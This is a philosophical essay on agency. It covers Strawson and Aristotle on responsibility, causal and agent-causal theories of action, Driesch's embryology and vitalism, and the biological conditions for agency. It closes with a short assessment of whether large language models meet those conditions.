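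Strawson's regress applies here too, since the actions that first formed a man's character had causes of their own. Aristotle would hardly deny this, since he says in Book II that the habits we acquire in childhood make all the difference, and children do not choose their parents or teachers. But a man can be a partial cause of his character without being its first cause. Aristotle also observes that if people are not responsible for their vices because they do not control how things appear to them, they can take no credit for their virtues either. Strawson would accept this conclusion, but most people would be reluctant to.

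Leibniz gives us a similar share in shaping what we want. He thinks that we can't simply decide what to want, but that we can act now so that we will want something better later, as when a man who drinks too much starts walking home by a street without a tavern. Strawson agrees that people do such things, and denies only that doing them could ever make people responsible in the sense that would make it just to reward them with heaven or punish them with hell.

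Klemick's *Two Sorts of Self-Creation* describes the Basic Argument as a threat to any kind of responsibility robust enough to support our moral practices. That threat is doubtful if those practices need only what Aristotle describes. Hartman's *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* points out that common sense partly supports and partly contradicts the idea that we must have created ourselves. We blame a cruel man without asking whether he made himself cruel, yet we may soften when we hear about his childhood. This is poor support for an absolute requirement like Strawson's step 2, and better support for responsibility that comes in degrees.

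Ernie meets Aristotle's standard as well as anyone does. He got his start from Diana, just as other people get theirs from parents and luck. Since then he has regularly deliberated and exercised self-control, and each time he has helped to form the man who acts thirty years later.

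## Does an action need the agent itself as its cause?

Wherever Ernie's character came from, sometimes he raises his arm and sometimes his arm merely goes up. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sleeper's arm goes up because someone tickles him, but he hasn't raised it. The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left if we subtract the arm's going up from somebody's raising it. Descartes and Hobbes thought the difference lay in the cause, which for an action is a desire or an act of will. Most philosophers of action still give an answer of this kind, but a minority think the cause has to be the agent itself.

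### Beliefs and desires as causes

Donald Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) collects the papers behind the most influential modern version. On his account, someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and believes that this action is of that kind. The attitude can be a desire, a sense of duty or a passing whim. For example, a cook adds sage to a stew because she wants to improve the taste and believes sage will do it. Davidson holds that the attitude and belief together cause the action.

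When Davidson first argued in 1963 that reasons cause actions, many philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein thought that reasons explain an action by making sense of it, not by causing it. Davidson replied that people can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose a driver who uses hand signals raises his arm just before a turn. He knows he ought to signal, so he has a reason to raise it, but perhaps he is waving to a friend. Either reason would make sense of the movement. If we say that he raised his arm *because* he wanted to signal, we seem to mean that this desire produced the movement, and Davidson knew of no better account of the "because".

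An action can also have effects that the agent never intended. A man flips a switch, turns on the light and alerts a prowler he doesn't know about. For Davidson this is a single action with several descriptions, and it is the man's action because it was intentional under at least one of them. Similarly, if a naval officer presses a button to order tea but fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*, he has sunk the ship. If a wave had thrown him against the button, the ship would still have sunk, but he would not have been the agent.

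The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the resulting view the standard theory. It holds that something is an intentional action if the right mental states and events cause it in the right way. Much of this is Aristotelian. On Aristotle's account, a desire and a perception set a duck swimming, and Davidson defends Aristotle for treating wanting as a cause. Leibniz also explained what a soul does next by its present perceptions and appetitions, but he explained its pains in the same way, whereas Davidson wanted to distinguish actions from everything else.

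### The climber who lets go

The phrase "in the right way" is hard to define, as an example from Davidson shows. A climber is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows he could be rid of them by loosening his hold. This thought so unnerves him that his hand loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused him to do so, but he didn't let go intentionally.

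It doesn't help to require an extra step, such as a desire to loosen his hold. That desire could unnerve him too.

The climber's case is harder than cases in which something goes wrong outside the body. In an example of Daniel Bennett's, a man shoots at someone and misses by a mile, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample and kill the victim. The gunman certainly fired the gun intentionally, but David Armstrong suggested that to kill intentionally he must also bring about the death roughly as he planned. This condition might explain why the gunman didn't kill the victim intentionally. In the climber's case, however, the only thing to plan was the loosening of the hand, and the hand did loosen.

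Davidson despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action. He still thought that actions have such causes but gave up on defining action by them. Most other defenders of the causal theory have kept looking for a definition. Tännsjö, in *On deviant causal chains*, argues that we don't need a general criterion for when attitudes cause an action "in the right way". That is reasonable if we only want to know whether reasons are causes. But if we want to know what an action is, the definition would be circular if "in the right way" just meant "in whatever way makes it an action".

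Hornsby, in *Agency and Alienation*, thinks we should use a person's abilities to explain what it is for a movement to be caused in the right way. Someone raises her arm intentionally if she tries to raise it and, in trying, exercises her capacity to raise it at will, so that the arm rises because she tries. If a neuroscientist detects her attempt and lifts the arm for her, it still rises because she tried, but she has not exercised that capacity. People with anarchic hand syndrome, a rare result of brain injury, also don't exercise it when their hand moves against their will.

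Hornsby admits that the account is circular, since we can't say what the capacity is without mentioning the raising of arms. It is still informative, much like Aristotle's comparison of someone who knows grammar with someone who is using it. The climber can let go at will, just as a literate adult can read, but he isn't using that ability when his hand slips. In 2025 Buckareff connected the problem of deviant causes with his argument that Plum exercises no agency when neuroscientists steer his decision.

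### An agent among the workings of the mind

Even when a desire causes a movement in the normal way, the standard theory can seem to give the agent no role. The American philosopher David Velleman objected in 1992 that, in this theory, states cause movements and the person is only the place where this happens. Wallace, in *Agency*, quotes Velleman's description of the problem as "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind".

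Velleman's evidence comes from people who feel detached from what they do. An addict injects heroin although she knows it would be better not to. Someone apologises for a remark by saying that it was his resentment speaking. In each case a desire and a belief cause the behaviour, but the person doesn't seem to take full part in it. Since we can disown almost any motive like this, Velleman concluded that a person doesn't take part in an action merely because their motives cause it.

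Velleman wanted to avoid making the agent an extra cause, so he looked for a motive that nobody could disown while remaining an agent. He proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. When someone weighs revenge against forgiveness, this desire adds its force to whichever seems to have the better reasons behind it. On his view, this is what we describe as the person deciding between them. Michael Bratman gives a similar role to long-term policies, such as a policy of not counting one's wish for revenge as a reason, because they unify a person's life over time.

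According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred Mele replies that a desire can't be the agent, since agents deliberate and decide and desires do neither. He also thinks the addict does take part in what she does, though in a defective way. Aristotle made a similar point in *De Anima* I.4, where he writes that it is better to say the human being pities, learns or thinks with the soul than to say the soul does these things.

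Mele seems right about the addict, but Velleman's question also arises for wholehearted actions. *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, a dissertation on the standard theory, asks how a movement caused by mental states can count as the movement of the whole agent. It argues that the sophisticated motives Velleman and Bratman describe presuppose a simpler power to start and control one's own movements. If so, adding such motives to the theory will not explain the agent's role in action.

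Leibniz faces the same question. If each perception and appetition in a soul leads to the next, as Rutherford reads him, it is not obvious what the soul contributes apart from having them.

Hornsby thinks the agent seems to disappear because philosophers look for it among events inside the skull. She imagines that Jane has read a complete account of the nerve impulses involved when someone moves his arm, and that the account never mentions a human being. Jane would know how the arm comes to rise but could not find anybody raising it. Hornsby concludes that the agent is the human being, so we should not search for it among those events.

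This explains Jane's puzzlement, but it doesn't show that a description of the nerve impulses leaves anything out. A complete list of the positions of water molecules wouldn't include a wave either. Wallace makes the related point that we might be unable to work out facts about agents from facts about events even if an agent's causing something consists only of such events. He takes the complaint seriously because it is incredible, by common sense, that our agency is only what our mental states do. But he finds it just as incredible that agents are among the basic parts of reality, so he looks for a better way to explain agents in terms of simpler things.

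### Guidance and the spider

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt objects that the standard theory distinguishes an action from a mere movement by what happened beforehand, so the two could be exactly alike while they were going on. He thought that acting consists in guiding the movement while it happens. *The Disappearing Agent and the Phenomenology of Agency* (2024) similarly describes the bare theory as one on which mental states start a movement but neither sustain nor guide it.

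Carter sets out a definition of action as purposive movement that the agent guides. Behaviour is purposive when something stands ready to adjust it to make up for forces that would otherwise push it off course. The widening of a pupil when the light fades is purposive in this sense, but it isn't an action, because the person doesn't guide it.

An agent can guide a movement without doing anything to it. Frankfurt imagines a driver whose car is coasting downhill. He is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he never touches the brake or turns the wheel. Although gravity supplies all the energy, the car is still under his guidance because he is ready to intervene if he needs to.

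Frankfurt used a spider to extend the idea beyond persons. A spider walks along the ground. Then a boy ties strings to its legs and pulls them so that they move in the same pattern. The argument is roughly:

1. The walking is something the spider does, but the movement on the strings is not.
2. This is the same contrast as the one between a person's raising an arm and the arm's merely going up.
3. Spiders don't reflect on their motives or form policies.
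4. So the contrast in human beings can't depend on those abilities either.

*Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, a set of teaching notes by Butterfill, quotes Frankfurt's claim that "there are numerous agents besides ourselves". Davidson could not agree that spiders act intentionally, since he thought only creatures with language have beliefs. His defenders can reject step 2 and say that intentional action is one kind of agency among several. That seems a reasonable reply, but the standard theory then no longer explains what a walking spider and a voting human have in common.

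Frankfurt's appeal to guidance also explains the climber's case better than a list of causes does. If the climber's hand slips, he isn't controlling it as it opens, whatever started the movement. But Frankfurt still has to explain why the spider guides its legs, while only a mechanism in the eye guides the pupil. It seems right that the whole animal controls the legs and only a part of it controls the pupil, but this brings back the question of what it takes for the whole animal to do something.

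Aristotle would have accepted Frankfurt's example of the spider, since he thought that animals act voluntarily without choosing. Frankfurt's emphasis on correcting for disturbances is newer. Aristotle didn't make such correction a condition of voluntary movement, and Leibniz could not have used it to explain how a soul acts, because on his view no other created thing can disturb a soul.

### A staff, a stone, a hand and a man

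Other philosophers think that the agent must be a cause in its own right. Chisholm (1964), in *Human Freedom and the Self*, opens with Aristotle's example of a man whose hand moves a staff that moves a stone, but his argument starts from responsibility. If one man shoots another because somebody else forced his finger onto the trigger, the shot wasn't up to him. Chisholm thinks the same is true if the man's own beliefs and desires caused the shot, unless he was responsible for having them. If he wasn't, he is no more responsible for giving in to his desires than a badly built dam is for giving way to a flood.

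Defenders of determinism often reply that the man could have held his fire, in the sense that he would have done so if he had chosen to. Chisholm answers that this might be true even of a man who was unable to choose to hold his fire, and such a man could not have held it.

But it would not help if the shot had no cause, since then nobody would be responsible for it. Chisholm concludes that the agent must cause at least one of the events involved, and that no other event causes that one. He calls this "immanent causation", as opposed to ordinary "transeunt" causation, in which one event causes another. When a man moves a stone with a staff, the staff's motion causes the stone's, the hand's motion causes the staff's, and muscles and nerves move the hand. Somewhere in the brain there is an event that the man himself causes. He need not know about it, just as he can pick up the staff without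 knowing that he stirs the air or takes its weight off the grass.

Chisholm concludes that each of us is "a prime mover unmoved". The phrase comes from Aristotle, who held only part of this view. Aristotle also ended the chain of causes with the man, but he thought that perceiving and wanting something moves an animal to act. Chisholm holds that nothing causes us to cause our actions, and that our desires need not determine them. His agent therefore resembles a Leibnizian soul in that nothing outside it causes its actions, though Leibniz thought the soul always follows its strongest inclination.

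Chisholm borrows Leibniz's phrase that motives "incline without necessitating". Leibniz explained it by saying that the opposite action involves no contradiction, but Chisholm rejects this explanation because causes could still make the action inevitable. His own account uses an official who would never ask for a bribe but sees someone leaving $10,000 for him behind the garage. The official can resist the temptation to arrange the bribe but can't bring himself to stop it, so for Chisholm, his motive inclines him to arrange it without necessitating it. The example is true to life, but the official isn't fully free of his desires, since his motive still makes him unable to refuse.

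### What does the agent add?

Davidson raised a dilemma for views of this kind. A simple action, such as moving a finger, is one the agent doesn't do by doing something else. Is the agent's causing of this action a separate event from the action?

- If it is, it may be a further action, in which case moving the finger wasn't the simple action after all. Or it may be a causing that isn't something the agent does, which is more mysterious than the action it was supposed to explain.
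- If it isn't, then saying that the agent caused the action adds nothing to saying that the agent performed it.

When a brick breaks a window, we can explain how by saying that the brick's motion caused the breaking and citing laws about moving bricks and glass. Davidson saw no similar way to explain how an agent causes an action.

Chisholm had considered a version of this objection. He replied that event causation is no clearer, because we can also ask what we add to "B happened and then A happened" when we say that B caused A. Following the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, he also suggested that we have the idea of a cause only because we know our own power to produce effects. His reply only partly succeeds. We can test whether a brick hitting a window caused it to break by looking at similar cases. Chisholm denies that there are laws covering everything we do, so he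 can't appeal to similar cases in the same way.

Alvarez and Hyman (1998), in *Agents and Their Actions*, avoid the dilemma by denying that agents cause their actions. They hold that agents instead cause the *results* of their actions. When a woman raises her arm, she causes the arm to rise. Her raising it is her causing it to rise, and she doesn't have to cause the raising as well. Hornsby similarly says that a driver who slams on the brakes makes the car stop but does not cause her own slamming on of the brakes.

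This is a natural way of speaking, and it makes causation by agents much less mysterious. But it also makes agents very common. Alvarez and Hyman count oxygen as an agent when it rusts iron, so being an agent in their sense doesn't distinguish the duck from the falling stone or give the gunman the freedom Chisholm wanted for him.

O'Connor (1995) defends a view closer to Chisholm's in *Agent causation*, but prefers to call us "not wholly moved movers". Botham agrees with O'Connor that nothing can strictly produce someone's directly free action, though other things may contribute to it. Hunger might help explain why a man goes to the kitchen without making him go. This is closer to Aristotle's view than Chisholm's unmoved agent is, since Aristotle's duck also needs something to attract it.

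### Why at that moment?

The English philosopher C. D. Broad objected that if an agent itself causes an action, nothing explains why the action happens when it does. An event has a date, so it can help explain the date of its effect. But a man who gets up from his desk at 11:03 already existed at ten and still exists at noon, so citing him as the cause doesn't explain why he got up at 11:03. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this objection among the reasons most philosophers avoid treating enduring things as causes.

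Defenders of agent causation can reply that the man's circumstances change even if he persists. Perhaps the phone rang or he noticed the time. On Botham's distinction, such events, which happen at particular times, can contribute to his getting up without producing it. But many people get up without any such prompt, and when there is one, a critic will ask why the prompt isn't the cause.

They can also point out that the standard theory has a similar problem. Since nine o'clock, the man may have wanted coffee and believed that there was some in the kitchen. Davidson answered that some further event usually triggers the action, as when a driver signals at the moment he notices his turn. But if noticing the turn can explain the timing on Davidson's theory, his opponents can use it to help explain the timing too.

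A bolder reply is that a cause doesn't have to explain the exact time of its effect. A radioactive atom may decay today rather than tomorrow although nothing determines which day it decays. This weakens Broad's general principle, but it works less well as an account of action, because we usually think that the man has some control over when he gets up. The defender can add that the agent controls the timing by causing the movement at that moment, which is consistent but repeats the claim that Broad found unhelpful.

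Neither Aristotle nor Leibniz had this difficulty. In Aristotle's account, an animal moves as soon as its desire and perception come together, and in Leibniz's, each state of a soul follows from the one before. The difficulty arises only if the agent's causing an action doesn't consist in anything that happens in the agent, as in Chisholm's theory.

Some critics argue that the theory fails anyway, because a thing has its powers because of its properties, so perhaps the real cause is the event of its having those properties. We could answer that although an acid dissolves metal because it is acidic, the acid is still what dissolves it. Aristotle's remark about doing things *with* the soul suggests the same answer.

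Agents therefore do cause things. But we don't need Chisholm's special kind of causing to distinguish an action from a mere movement, since guidance and the exercise of a capacity already largely distinguish them. Chisholm proposed this kind of causing because he thought that if my desires caused my action, it wasn't up to me.

### Animals that settle things

Helen Steward, in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), extends a thought of this kind to many other animals. When an animal acts, she argues, it *settles* what its body will do, so this must have been open until then. If determinism were true, earlier events would have settled everything long before the animal existed. Steward concludes that determinism rules out all action, not just moral responsibility. Her agent is the whole animal, which has some control over its parts. According to Wallace, she also thinks that an analysis of action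 in terms of events would be circular, because it would have to mention the agent's settling things.

Steward's account fits the spider better than Chisholm's theory, which starts from guilt and innocence. It also makes the agent less exotic. But the argument depends on what "settling" means. A judge's ruling settles a case even if the law and the evidence allowed only one verdict and every lawyer could predict it. In that sense, a duck could settle which way it swims in a deterministic world. Steward needs a stronger sense, in which nothing earlier had already fixed the outcome. We can't tell by watching ducks that this is true of them, and most of us would probably still believe that ducks swim if physicists proved determinism.

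### Powers to act or refrain

Steward describes agency as a two-way power, and so does Maria Alvarez in "Agency and Two-Way Powers" (2013). Sugar's power to dissolve is one-way, because sugar dropped into hot tea under the right conditions must dissolve. A person with a two-way power can use it or not, even when everything needed to use it is in place.

The idea is usually traced to Aristotle, who distinguishes rational from non-rational powers in *Metaphysics* IX.2. Fire can only heat, but medicine can produce either health or disease, because it is a kind of knowledge, and a doctor who understands health also understands its absence. In IX.5 Aristotle adds that when fire meets something it can heat, it must heat it. If medicine worked the same way, a doctor who met a patient would have to make the patient both well and ill, which is impossible. So something else must decide between the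 two, and Aristotle says it is desire or choice.

This differs from the modern idea in three ways. Aristotle's rational powers can produce opposite results, not just action or restraint, as when a doctor uses medical knowledge to poison a patient instead of curing him. They also belong only to beings with reason, so Steward's animals would not have them. And Aristotle says that although the power alone leaves either result possible, a doctor who decisively desires one of them, and is with the patient and in a position to act, necessarily acts. Davidson could accept nearly all of this.

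In "What Could a Two-Way Power Be?" (2020), Kim Frost questions whether the modern idea of a two-way power is coherent. If acting and refraining are both instances of one thing, such as settling whether the arm goes up, then the agent has a one-way power to settle that question. If they aren't, the agent has two one-way powers, one to act and one to refrain. Neither case involves a special sort of power that distinguishes agents from everything else.

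Alvarez and Steward could accept the description in terms of settling and still reply that the conditions in the teacup fix whether the sugar dissolves, whereas the conditions before someone acts don't fix whether the arm goes up. But then the only difference is that prior conditions leave the action open, and calling the power "two-way" names that openness without explaining how the agent, rather than chance, decides the outcome. Aristotle explains this by saying that desire or choice decides, but his explanation removes the openness that Steward wants.

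Leibniz would have rejected two-way powers. He denied that a will could be evenly balanced, and he dismissed faculties without any act as fictions. But refraining from something means having the power to do it and not using that power, as when a literate adult leaves a letter unread.

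## What makes a living thing the agent of its own behaviour?

Frankfurt's spider controls its own legs when it walks, but Frankfurt did not explain why the whole spider, rather than some mechanism inside it, is in control. Biologists had faced a similar problem in the 1890s with embryos, which build themselves without anyone directing them. The German experimenters Wilhelm Roux and Hans Driesch disagreed about how embryos do this. Driesch (1867–1941) eventually decided that no mechanism could build an embryo, and he revived the word "entelechy" for what he thought mechanisms lacked.

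### Half a frog and a whole sea urchin

In 1888 Roux took two-cell frog embryos and killed one cell in each with a hot needle. According to *Experimental Embryology* (1909), the surviving cell went on dividing and produced an exact right or left half of an embryo, which ended abruptly where the dead tissue began. Roux concluded that each cell already had a fixed fate, like a tile in a mosaic.

Driesch agreed with Roux and set out to confirm the result. Kearl explains in *The Potency of the First Two Cleavage Cells in Echinoderm Development* that Driesch thought separating the two cells would be a more decisive test than killing one. In the spring of 1891 he put about a hundred two-celled sea urchin embryos in a small glass container and shook it hard for about five minutes. Only about ten cells came apart each time, so he repeated the procedure until he had about fifty.

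At first the cells seemed to prove Roux right. Each one divided as if its partner were still there, in a pattern that looked like half of a normal embryo. Driesch expected partial embryos, but the next day he found complete larvae, smaller than usual.

Roux's and Driesch's results seem to have differed mainly because Roux had left the dead cell attached. In 1910 Jesse McClendon separated the cells of frog embryos and got the same result as Driesch. Kearl adds that later experiments on other animals showed varying degrees of mosaic development.

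Driesch also squeezed sea urchin embryos between plates, which changed the directions in which the cells divided. Oxford University Press' *Further Development 2.2* explains that this moved nuclei from the region that normally forms the gut to the one that normally forms the outer layer. The larvae were still normal. Driesch concluded that what a cell becomes depends largely on its position in the whole.

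### Driesch's argument for entelechy

Driesch could have gone on to ask how a cell's position affects it. Instead he came to think that no physical answer was possible. The encyclopedia entry *Driesch, Hans Adolf Eduard (1867–1941)* dates his argument to a book of 1899, in which he called the early embryo a "harmonious equipotential system". It is equipotential because each part could form any part of the body, and harmonious because the parts actually formed fit together. In outline, he argued as follows:

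1. Any part of such an embryo can form any part of the body, and a fragment can form a small but complete whole.
2. A physical mechanism that built the body would have to be a machine, meaning a fixed arrangement of different parts.
3. A fragment of a machine does not contain the whole arrangement. Half a clock is not a small clock.
4. So no machine builds the body.
5. Something must still settle what each part becomes, since each could have become something else. As it is not a machine, it is not physical.

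Driesch held that a part's fate depends on the size of the whole, the part's position in it, and a further factor, E, which is the same for every part. He identified E with entelechy.

He also experimented on *Tubularia*, a relative of the jellyfish that can grow a new head with two rings of tentacles. While a new head was forming, he cut off one of the rings. Some animals completed the remaining ring and then grew the rest. Others dissolved what was left and started again, and others made two rings out of the one they had. Driesch compared them to an artist who has begun a landscape on too large a scale and can add more paper, rub everything out, or redraw parts of it. He did not treat this as a separate proof of entelechy, because he assumed that some difference in the animals' condition determined which route each took.

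Driesch said that he was giving Aristotle's word "entelechy" a new meaning. For Aristotle, the soul is a condition of a living body, whereas Driesch's entelechy is something that acts on the body. That is closer to how Leibniz used the word, although Leibniz denied that souls change what bodies do.

Driesch therefore had to explain how something non-physical could affect matter without breaking the laws of physics, a problem Leibniz had raised for Descartes. *Entelechy and Energy* (2024) connects Driesch's vitalism, the view that life needs a principle of its own, with the energy physics of his day. Driesch answered that entelechy adds no energy to the body, but only holds back chemical reactions that could otherwise happen and then releases them. In terms of the four senses of "source", entelechy would supply control but no energy. But it is hard to see how anything could hold back a reaction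 without physically influencing it.

### Why the argument failed

Biologists today usually reject entelechy because it isn't material. *Revisiting the Logical Empiricist Criticisms of Vitalism* (Chen, 2019) shows that some of Driesch's most important critics, the logical empiricists, rejected it because he had no precise laws for it with results that experimenters could check. These philosophers, who wanted to base knowledge on logic and observation, had no more interest in materialism as a doctrine about ultimate reality than in vitalism. They accepted atoms, which nobody could see either, because atoms played a part in such laws.

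The better objection is that entelechy doesn't predict how an embryo will develop. If half an embryo grows into a whole larva, Driesch can say that its entelechy restored the form. If it grows into half a larva, he can say that something prevented the entelechy from doing so. Entelechy gives us no way to predict that a dead cell left attached to a frog embryo will affect which of these happens.

The argument for entelechy also has a false step, the claim that a fragment can't contain what it takes to build the whole. In 1969 the biologist Lewis Wolpert described a simple model that does what Driesch thought no mechanism could. Imagine a row of cells of length L. The concentration of some chemical stays at 1 at the left end and 0 at the right end, and falls steadily in between. At a distance x from the left end, the concentration is

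c(x) = 1 − x/L

Every cell follows the same rule, turning blue if the concentration is above 2/3, red if it is below 1/3, and white otherwise. A row of thirty cells becomes a French flag with ten cells in each band. If we cut the row in half and the concentrations at the ends of each piece return to 1 and 0, each becomes a complete flag with five cells in each band.

Any cell in the row could have turned any colour. Its colour depends, as Driesch said, on the size of the whole and the cell's position in it. The further factor is a rule that every cell carries. The model is much simpler than an embryo, and it does not explain how the cut ends regain the right concentrations. But a physical system can keep its proportions after being cut in half.

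Sea urchins turned out to be less equipotential than Driesch thought. The egg's first two divisions run from top to bottom, so each of the cells he separated contained part of both ends. When the Swedish embryologist Sven Hörstadius later separated the top half of the embryo from the bottom half, the top half usually formed a hollow ball with no gut. He also found that certain cells from the bottom could make cells elsewhere in the embryo form a gut. Biologists have since identified many of the chemical signals by which cells influence one another in this way.

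### Parts that make one another

Driesch was right that the fate of a part depends on the whole, but wrong to think that this required something in addition to the parts. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) presents emergence as the alternative, which requires only the parts and the relation between them. It quotes C. D. Broad's definition, under which a whole made of parts A, B and C in a relation R has emergent properties if nobody could deduce them, even in theory, from complete knowledge of A, B and C separately or in other arrangements.

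Barandiaran illustrates the need for a concept of agency with a whispered word, which carries about a billionth of a joule but can lead millions of people to move to another country. Pushing those people there would take at least a billion joules. The difference in energy does not prove much, since a spark can also start a forest fire. The important question is how a system must be organised for its response to count as its own action.

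Kant had proposed an answer in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790). In section 64 he considers a tree. It produces other trees, and it grows by turning outside material into its own substance. Its parts also sustain each other. The tree produces its leaves, but it will die if it repeatedly loses them. Kant concludes that a tree is, in a sense, both cause and effect of itself.

In section 65 of the *Critique of Judgment*, Kant compares organisms with a watch. Every part of a watch is there for the sake of the others, but one wheel only moves another and does not make it. A watch can't replace a missing part or repair itself. The parts of an organism produce one another, so Kant says in section 66 that everything in it is both an end and a means.

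This explains the difference between an oak and a clock much better than saying that the oak is alive. Kant thought that we have to study organisms as if they had purposes, because we can't make sense of them in any other way. He meant this as a guide for our own judgement and did not claim to have discovered purposes in nature.

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described this kind of organisation without relying on purposes. They coined the word "autopoiesis", or self-production, to describe a system that continually makes its own components, including its boundary. The reactions in a cell make its membrane, which keeps the ingredients of those reactions together. At first, both insisted that such a system has no purpose and that purposes belong only to an observer's description of it, but Varela later changed his mind.

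The theoretical biologists Maël Montévil, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio have since made the idea more precise with the concept of a constraint. A constraint steers a process but stays the same while the process runs. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction without being used up. Over a longer time, constraints wear out and something has to renew them. A system has *closure of constraints* if each of its constraints depends on another for its renewal and helps to renew another.

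A very simplified cell might have three:

transporter → enzyme → membrane → transporter

- The transporter lets in raw material that the cell needs to make new enzymes.
- The enzyme speeds up the production of fats, which renew the membrane.
- The membrane stops the cell's building blocks from drifting away, so that the cell can make new transporters.

If any of the three stops working, the other two eventually wear out. The cell is still open to its surroundings, taking in food and expelling waste. Closure here means only that the parts that steer these flows renew one another. The water cycle is also circular, but it lacks this kind of closure because the rain that feeds a river does not steer a process that repairs the river.

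### Three conditions for an agent

A cell could maintain itself in this way without doing much else. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore propose three conditions for agency, each necessary and together sufficient. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings (individuality). It must change how it interacts with them, as the diver at the cliff edge does (interactional asymmetry). And it must do so according to its own norms (normativity).

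| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Meets a norm of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten that its mother warms | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the bacterium is an agent in the case described.

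They argue for the individuality condition by claiming that an agent's identity can't depend on an observer, because the observer is also an agent, whose identity would depend on another observer, and so on without end. They draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued that organisms have an identity of their own, whereas artefacts get theirs from people. The argument shows that some identities don't depend on an observer, but it doesn't show that every agent must have such an identity. Some agents could have boundaries that other agents drew.

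Barandiaran and colleagues also describe a type of system that would meet all three conditions. It is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down without the network. These dependencies determine what belongs to the system. An oak depends on the sun, but the sun is part of its surroundings because it does not depend on the oak. The norms come from the conditions the network needs to continue. The system is an agent if it changes how it interacts with its surroundings in ways that help keep some of its processes going.

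Barandiaran and colleagues allow that patterns of brain activity or social habits, not just chemical processes, could form such a network. So on their view, being alive is enough for agency in its simplest form but may not be necessary.

### A bacterium looks for sugar

The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims by turning its flagella, which are long, thin filaments. When they turn one way it swims fairly straight, and when some of them turn the other way it tumbles and sets off in a new direction. As it swims, it responds to whether the concentration of sugar is higher or lower than a moment ago, and it tumbles less often when the concentration is rising. Runs towards the sugar therefore last longer than runs away from it, so on average the bacterium moves towards the sugar without steering. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that although we see a cell moving through space, the bacterium receives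 only a series of stronger and weaker intensities.

The bacterium meets the three conditions. It produces its own membrane and the reactions inside it, which makes it an individual. Sugar is good for it and some other chemicals are bad for it because of what those reactions need. It changes what it will meet next by changing how often it tumbles. The sugar affects its receptors without pushing it along, much as the sight of weed affects Aristotle's duck.

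However, the American biochemist Julius Adler showed in the 1960s that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals it can't use as food. This swimming does not help to maintain the cell, so on a strict reading of the definition it would not count as an action, even though the same mechanism leads the cell to sugar. It seems better to call it a mistaken action, but then the norm has to apply to what the mechanism generally does for the cell, not to each separate swim.

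### Is the whole organism a cause?

Potter and Mitchell start from the debate about agent causation. They want to show that an organism can cause things as a whole without Chisholm's special kind of causation. In their view, the organism could fail to explain its own behaviour in three ways: its surroundings, some part inside it, or the smallest physical particles might cause all of it instead.

To deal with these threats, they propose eight criteria, each of which an organism can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Three of them answer the first threat. An organism has a boundary that keeps it out of equilibrium with its surroundings ("thermodynamic autonomy"), it persists, and it is active without outside prompting. Swimming and walking, for example, depend partly on nerve circuits that produce a rhythm spontaneously, so a stimulus adjusts activity already under way.

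Potter and Mitchell answer the second threat by appealing to holistic integration. In *E. coli*, a change in the cell's metabolic state can change its response to the same stimulus. They argue that the pathway biologists can trace from the receptor to the flagella seems to move the cell by itself only because experimenters hold the rest of the cell constant.

Against the third threat, they argue that physics does not fully determine what happens at the lowest level, and that many low-level states can have the same effect. A neuron may fire whenever enough signals arrive within a short time, whatever their exact timing. Suppose A′ and A″ are two ways for enough signals to arrive, and B′ is a case where too few do. The neuron still fires if A″ replaces A′, but not if B′ does. So it is more accurate to say that the neuron fired because enough signals arrived than to say that it fired because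 of A′.

This is a good reason to explain behaviour at a higher level, but it doesn't show that the higher level adds a cause of its own, since A′ was also enough to make the neuron fire. Indeterminacy doesn't help much either, because chance might decide between two outcomes that the physical state leaves open.

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, also find holistic integration insufficient, because parts that interact closely are still only interacting parts. They separate the question of how a system starts an action from how it draws its own boundary, and concentrate on the first. In their model, a higher level with its own laws sets targets, and feedback adjusts the lower level to match them. A sequence selects the targets, and the current state of the lower level does not determine that sequence. But a real organism would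 have to store the sequence physically, so the higher level may not be as independent as the model requires.

Potter and Mitchell's last two criteria are history and norms that apply to the whole agent. They argue that sugar means something good to a bacterium because its ancestors survived by moving towards sugar. This explains Adler's result well, since a mechanism that usually led to food could persist even if it sometimes leads to something useless. They add that natural selection generally favours or eliminates whole organisms, so the meaning belongs to the organism, not to its parts.

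Barandiaran and colleagues instead derive norms from what the organism needs now. Suppose chemists assemble a simple cell from scratch. It has no ancestors, so on Potter and Mitchell's account sugar has no meaning for it yet, even if it will fall apart without sugar. The account based on present needs handles this case better, because the cell's need for sugar is enough. It does worse with Pacific salmon, which swim upriver to breed and then die. Their journey succeeds by the standard of natural selection, but it does not help keep the fish alive.

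### Language models

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions to large language models of the kind behind ChatGPT. They also consider attempts to turn these models into agents by adding memory, planning, self-evaluation, software tools and interaction with other models.

Barandiaran and Almendros judge that language models fail the individuality condition because people and machines outside the model produce and maintain it. The models fail the normativity condition because their goals come from training targets that people chose, and because nothing they do puts their own existence at risk. Their verdict on interactional asymmetry is mixed. A bare model only responds to prompts, but its own output becomes part of its input, and with the right additions it can partly shape what it will respond to next. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language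 models are automata, which can carry out long sequences of operations without help but don't set their own norms.

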